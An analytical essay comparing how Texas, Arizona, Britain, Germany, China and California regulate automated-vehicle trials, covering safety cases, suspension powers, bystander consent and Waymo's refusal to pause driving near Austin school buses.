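In Texas, a company needs authorization only to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a written statement much like Arizona's and a plan for emergency services, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must approve any complete application. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, and the authorization is free and never expires. A trial with a safety driver apparently needs no authorization, so Avride's operators could have had the same sixteen crashes under the new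 system without the state reviewing the trial. These priorities are backwards, because early software with a bored supervisor may be more dangerous than mature software with nobody on board.

The Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group, praises Arizona's minimal reporting requirements and narrow limits on regulators' powers for giving companies "regulatory certainty". Companies did come, and Waymo built up much of its good safety record around Phoenix, so a company can evidently test carefully under light rules. But Uber also tested in Arizona, and nobody there made it add the precautions it lacked.

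Britain separates trials with a safety driver from driverless pilots. For trials with a safety driver, according to the *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*, the law requires a driver or operator who can override the vehicle, though that person need not be inside it. The government clarified the safety-driver guidance in June 2026, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Under the code, testers should also prepare a detailed safety case and, as Pinsent Masons' *Driverless cars code strengthened* explains, publish a summary. Unlike California, Britain has no state body that approves or refuses the safety case. Instead, under the *Trialling organisation guidance* from TRL, a British transport research organization, testers must demonstrate a suitable safety case to local authorities, landowners and insurers. Insurers have a financial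 reason to check it carefully, but a small council may have nobody who can judge an argument about perception software.

For driverless pilots, the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) is much stricter. The Vehicle Certification Agency reviews the safety case and, on the government's behalf, issues an order exempting the vehicle from certain rules. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, a higher standard than that of the average driver. The company must notify the authorities of some incidents within 24 hours and report others within 30 days. A car without manual controls, such as Tesla's Cybercab, would be unlikely to get vehicle approval under the current routes. Regulations for passenger permits took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026).

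The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is aimed at vehicles ready for sale, so trials of prototypes still fall largely under national law. In Germany, section 1i of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which can attach safety conditions. Someone must supervise the vehicle continuously, and that person must be on site if the system is designed to drive without a driver.

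China's national trial rules, also from 2021, leave approval to provincial and city authorities, and cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have added rules of their own. A company submits a safety self-declaration, results from a closed test site and a plan that analyses the risks and gives countermeasures. Unlike Arizona's form, the self-declaration comes with test results and a risk plan that the authorities can reject.

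### How a safety case ties hazards to precautions

PAS 1881, a specification first published by the British Standards Institution in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated-vehicle trial should cover. This includes the vehicle, the route, the crew, emergency plans and control of changes. Developers identify each hazard, choose mitigations, and supply evidence that those mitigations work on the roads used in the trial. The table shows invented entries for a trial on a street with parked vans.

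| Hazard | Mitigation | Evidence | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses a person stepping out from behind a van | Safety driver and a 20 mph cap | Staged failures on a track, timing the driver's response | No faster testing on this street |
| The safety driver looks away | Camera with an alarm, frequent breaks | Alarm logs and reviewed recordings | A second alarm ends the shift |
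| An update makes the car brake later | Simulation and track tests before release | Results for that exact version | The old version stays until the new one passes |
| The car blocks a fire engine | A route that avoids the station | Route survey and a drill with the fire service | No diversions past the station |

Reviewers can identify a weak safety case from its evidence column. Uber could have listed its phone ban and cabin camera as safeguards against the second hazard, but it couldn't have shown that anyone regularly watched the recordings. A reviewer who asked for the results of last month's checks on the recordings would have found the problem without understanding Uber's software.

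TRL describes the aim as reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this broadly means adopting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second crew member costs £30 an hour and halves deaths in a trial that would otherwise kill one person per 10 million miles. At 25 mph, that distance takes 400,000 hours, so the second person costs £12 million and prevents half a death, or £24 million per life saved. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the developer might argue that this is grossly disproportionate. But if the trial would otherwise kill one person per million miles, the cost falls to £2.4 million per life saved, and refusing to pay it would be hard to defend.

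When the trial begins, the developer doesn't know which of these rates is right. The people writing the safety case can therefore justify leaving out a precaution just by starting from an optimistic estimate, and they usually want the trial to go ahead.

Safety cases have failed in other industries. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Requiring a safety case is therefore not enough, and someone who doesn't gain from approval also has to look for flaws in it.

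### What happened to the Tempe recommendations

The Safety Board asked for something similar after Elaine Herzberg's death. In December 2019, it recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing a developmental system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate whether the plans include appropriate safeguards, including monitoring of the safety driver (NTSB, 2019). It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish its safety management system.

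The federal regulator declined to adopt the NTSB's recommendations. NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more consensus, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

NHTSA had a point about the driving software. There was no accepted score for a perception system in 2020, and a regulator that collects reports it can't judge may give the public false confidence. But NHTSA could have asked, without industry consensus, whether anybody was watching the safety driver and whether the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes were on. The answers would have exposed some of Uber's worst decisions. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021. These help it find defects after a crash, but the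 rule doesn't require anyone to review a safety plan beforehand.

Arizona's current form falls well short of what the NTSB wanted. A company must affirm on it that its operators are trained, but need not explain how it will keep them attentive, and the state's published process mentions no expert panel. State law may make adding one difficult. FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2025) reproduces a provision that bars the two responsible agencies from making "unreasonable or unduly burdensome" rules. Requiring a one-page plan for inattentive drivers would hardly be either, but a company could challenge a requirement for a long expert review.

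The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Arizona, but California came closest to adopting them. It introduced a requirement for a safety case more than six years after the NTSB's letters, and consulting experts is still optional.

### Stopping a trial

A regulator can suspend a company's permits if it decides the cars are too dangerous, as the California DMV did to Cruise on October 24, 2023. The department said Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and covered driverless testing and driverless service, but Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. Cruise paused driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

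The suspension was effective, but it did not come until 22 days after the crash. The DMV and Cruise disagreed about whether officials had seen the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Whoever was right, the delay shows that the power to stop a trial is of little use while the company controls what information the regulator gets.

The 2026 rules fix some of this. A company must give the DMV the full crash report it sends to NHTSA, without the redactions made in the public version. The DMV's definition of an imminent hazard now includes making a severe injury worse, which seems to be a direct response to Cruise. But the rules only require cars to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. The Cruise car began dragging the woman almost two seconds after hitting her, so a recorder that met this minimum and stopped at the impact would have missed the dragging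 that led to the suspension.

California can also now impose limits short of a suspension. It can cut the size of a fleet, its area or its hours, or require a person on board. Its order keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways is one such limit. These powers make it easier to act early, since the regulator no longer has to choose between doing nothing and shutting down a business.

Texas acts much more slowly in a dangerous case. If a vehicle endangers the public, the department first sends a notice and allows a "reasonable period" for repairs. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the department issues a decision. The company then has up to ten days to request a review, and the department has up to ten more to finish it. The car can keep driving under its authorization until the suspension takes effect. The company can then ask for a hearing, and it gets its authorization back automatically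 if the state fails to hold one within 60 days.

Strangely, the same department can suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to update its paperwork. Arizona has a similar imbalance. It can order a company to stop at once for failing to file its statement or police plan. When a car seems unsafe, however, the process described in Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025) starts with a request for information. There are reasons to protect companies from officials who act hastily on a viral video, but a car that seems unsafe is much more likely to injure someone than a missing form is.

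### Experiments without consent

Even if all of these rules worked perfectly, critics of open-road trials would still object that pedestrians bear some of the risk of a company's experiment without having agreed to take part. Passengers can decline a ride and safety drivers can quit, but people who live on the test route have to cross the street.

The usual rules for research don't settle the matter. The main American regulation on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, mostly covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct. It defines a subject as someone researchers interact with or collect identifiable information about. A company can argue that it is studying the car, not the pedestrian. That argument is questionable, since the car records her movements and engineers may use them to train the software that predicts where people will walk. Even if she isn't legally a research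 subject, the moral objection to putting her at risk still applies.

Defenders of trials are right that testers can't get consent from everyone on a road. If every pedestrian had a veto, neither trials nor driving lessons could take place. But testers may still owe bystanders other protections. Emergency medicine has a similar problem, because unconscious patients can't agree to try a new treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration allows some emergency studies without individual consent, but researchers must consult the local community, announce the study publicly and have an independent committee monitor the results. Companies have a weaker case for testing without consent, because the patients in these studies must stand to benefit directly from the treatment, while a pedestrian gets no benefit from being near a test car that day.

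Current practice does little to meet this standard. California requires developers to tell local authorities the streets, dates, hours and number of cars in advance, but only for driverless tests, and the city can't refuse. Britain expects developers to publish a safety summary, which residents can at least read. Serious community consultation would mean publishing the summary and the planned routes before testing, collecting objections and making the developer answer them. Individual residents couldn't veto a trial, but the company would no longer decide alone which risks needed explaining.

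The comparison between test vehicles and new drivers is better than critics sometimes admit. Teenagers learning to drive also put strangers at risk without their consent, and society accepts this because people need to learn somewhere. However, learners usually need a permit and a supervisor, and must later pass a test. Arizona and Texas require no equivalent exam for a test car with a safety driver. A bad software update can also give an entire fleet the same mistake overnight, whereas a learner's mistakes are limited to one car. The comparison therefore justifies letting machines learn in public under supervision, but not supervision as lax as Uber's.

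A reasonable minimum is that a trial should expose bystanders to no more danger than ordinary traffic does, which is roughly the risk they already accept by going outside. This is hard to prove because a new prototype has driven too few miles to give a useful crash rate. Before a trial, the case for safety therefore has to rest mainly on the mitigations: whether the driver is attentive, whether the car is slow enough to stop, and whether someone has checked both.

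### Does delay cost lives?

The strongest argument for accepting extra risk is that human drivers kill so many people that any delay in developing something better also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made a version of this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared introducing automated cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, the earlier introduction saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades.

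The argument against delay deserves serious consideration. If a mature system would save 1,000 lives a year, a one-week delay would lead to about 19 more deaths. Those deaths would be as real as Herzberg's, even though nobody would ever know who the victims were.

But Kalra and Groves assume the cars are already safer than human drivers, and a developer in an early trial doesn't know whether its cars are. Also, if finishing a week early saves 19 lives, a company could defend a trial that killed ten pedestrians so long as it finished that much sooner. I doubt many people would accept that, and people living on the test route certainly wouldn't.

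The more practical flaw is that the future benefit comes from automated driving in general, whereas a regulator has to decide whether one trial has adequate precautions. Uber could have put a second employee back in the car without giving up on the technology. Only the delay that a precaution itself causes counts against it, and a bad crash causes delay too. Uber stayed off public roads for about 39 weeks after the Tempe crash. If a precaution delays testing by a week but lowers the chance of such a crash by five percentage points, it prevents about two weeks of stoppage on average, so the trial can be expected to finish sooner. The precaution breaks even if it lowers that chance by about 2.6 percentage points.

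These numbers are invented, and some precautions will fail the test. A company that argues that delay does harm should at least do this calculation for the precaution it wants to skip.

### Is lower total harm enough?

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a fleet's net risk should be low, but that this isn't sufficient. Net risk is the total harm a fleet causes compared with the harm human drivers would have caused. They say a fleet with low net risk could still be unacceptable if it shifts harm onto vulnerable people, drives negligently, or keeps repeating a dangerous mistake that its owner knows about.

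Ordinary traffic law works in much the same way. A driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even if she has driven carefully for thirty years.

The best reply to Koopman and Widen is that each extra condition can keep a life-saving fleet off the road. If robotaxis would prevent 50 deaths and cause five of a new kind, banning them would result in 45 more deaths. Human drivers also distribute harm unfairly, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them for it. On this view, Koopman and Widen give identifiable victims too much weight relative to those we can't identify.

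That is a good argument against banning a fleet with Waymo's record, particularly since its cars injured fewer pedestrians and cyclists as well as fewer people overall. But it gives little reason not to fix or restrict one dangerous behaviour, since doing so would preserve most of the benefit. It is also of little use for early trials, because nobody can calculate the net risk of a prototype that has driven 50,000 miles. Regulators have to look at its conduct and precautions whether or not they agree with Koopman and Widen.

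### School hours in Austin

In November 2025, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Waymo refused, citing its software updates and its low rate of injury crashes.

A rough calculation shows that the refusal wasn't absurd. If Waymo drove 15,000 miles during those hours each school day, an eight-week pause would move 600,000 miles to human drivers. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 82% fewer, the pause would cause about 1.5 extra injury crashes. It would also prevent 12 illegal passes, at the autumn rate of 1.5 a week. The pause would reduce injuries only if more than about one in eight of those passes hurt somebody, and none of the known passes had.

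But this calculation counts a sore neck the same as a child's death. Most injuries in ordinary crashes are minor, whereas a car that hits a child getting off a bus can easily kill. The calculation also assumes that a human-driven mile would replace every robotaxi mile, although robotaxis drive some of their miles empty. Changing either assumption makes the district's request look much better.

Both sides also had options short of a full pause. The district knows when and where its buses stop. Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets at those times, or put an employee on board during school hours. Either measure would have kept most of the service running. A company that rejects a full pause should explain publicly why it can't accept a narrower restriction.

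Waymo could decide for itself whether its cars drove past schools because almost no one else had the power to decide. Texas bars its political subdivisions, which include school districts, from regulating how automated vehicles operate. The state's own authorization system was not yet enforceable. NHTSA was investigating, but a defect investigation is too slow to settle whether cars may drive past a school the following week.

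The new Texas system might not have helped much. The department can act only if a car's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. If each illegal pass had a 1% chance of seriously injuring a child, 12 passes would carry a total risk of about 11%. Most parents would find that intolerable, but it isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense. In California, by contrast, the DMV can impose restrictions such as reducing a fleet's hours.

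Companies have fair arguments against letting local officials approve trials. A robotaxi service can't easily follow different rules in every school district, and a city may object for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as protecting taxi drivers. School district officials also see the buses their students ride, but not the crashes that robotaxis may prevent elsewhere in the city.

Local officials notice problems that distant regulators miss. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in San Francisco despite objections from the city, whose fire department had complained about the cars getting in its way. About a week later, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV's new rules leave the commission's own robotaxi requirements unchanged, according to Covington's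 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Local bodies have more say in Britain, where the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the local licensing authority's consent before a taxi-like service can get a permit.

In a case like Austin's, a state regulator seems best placed to make the final decision, provided that it can restrict hours or streets within days and must answer a school district's request with published reasons. Waymo should supply the data, including how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass. It shouldn't make the decision itself, because it would be weighing its own fares against a risk to children.
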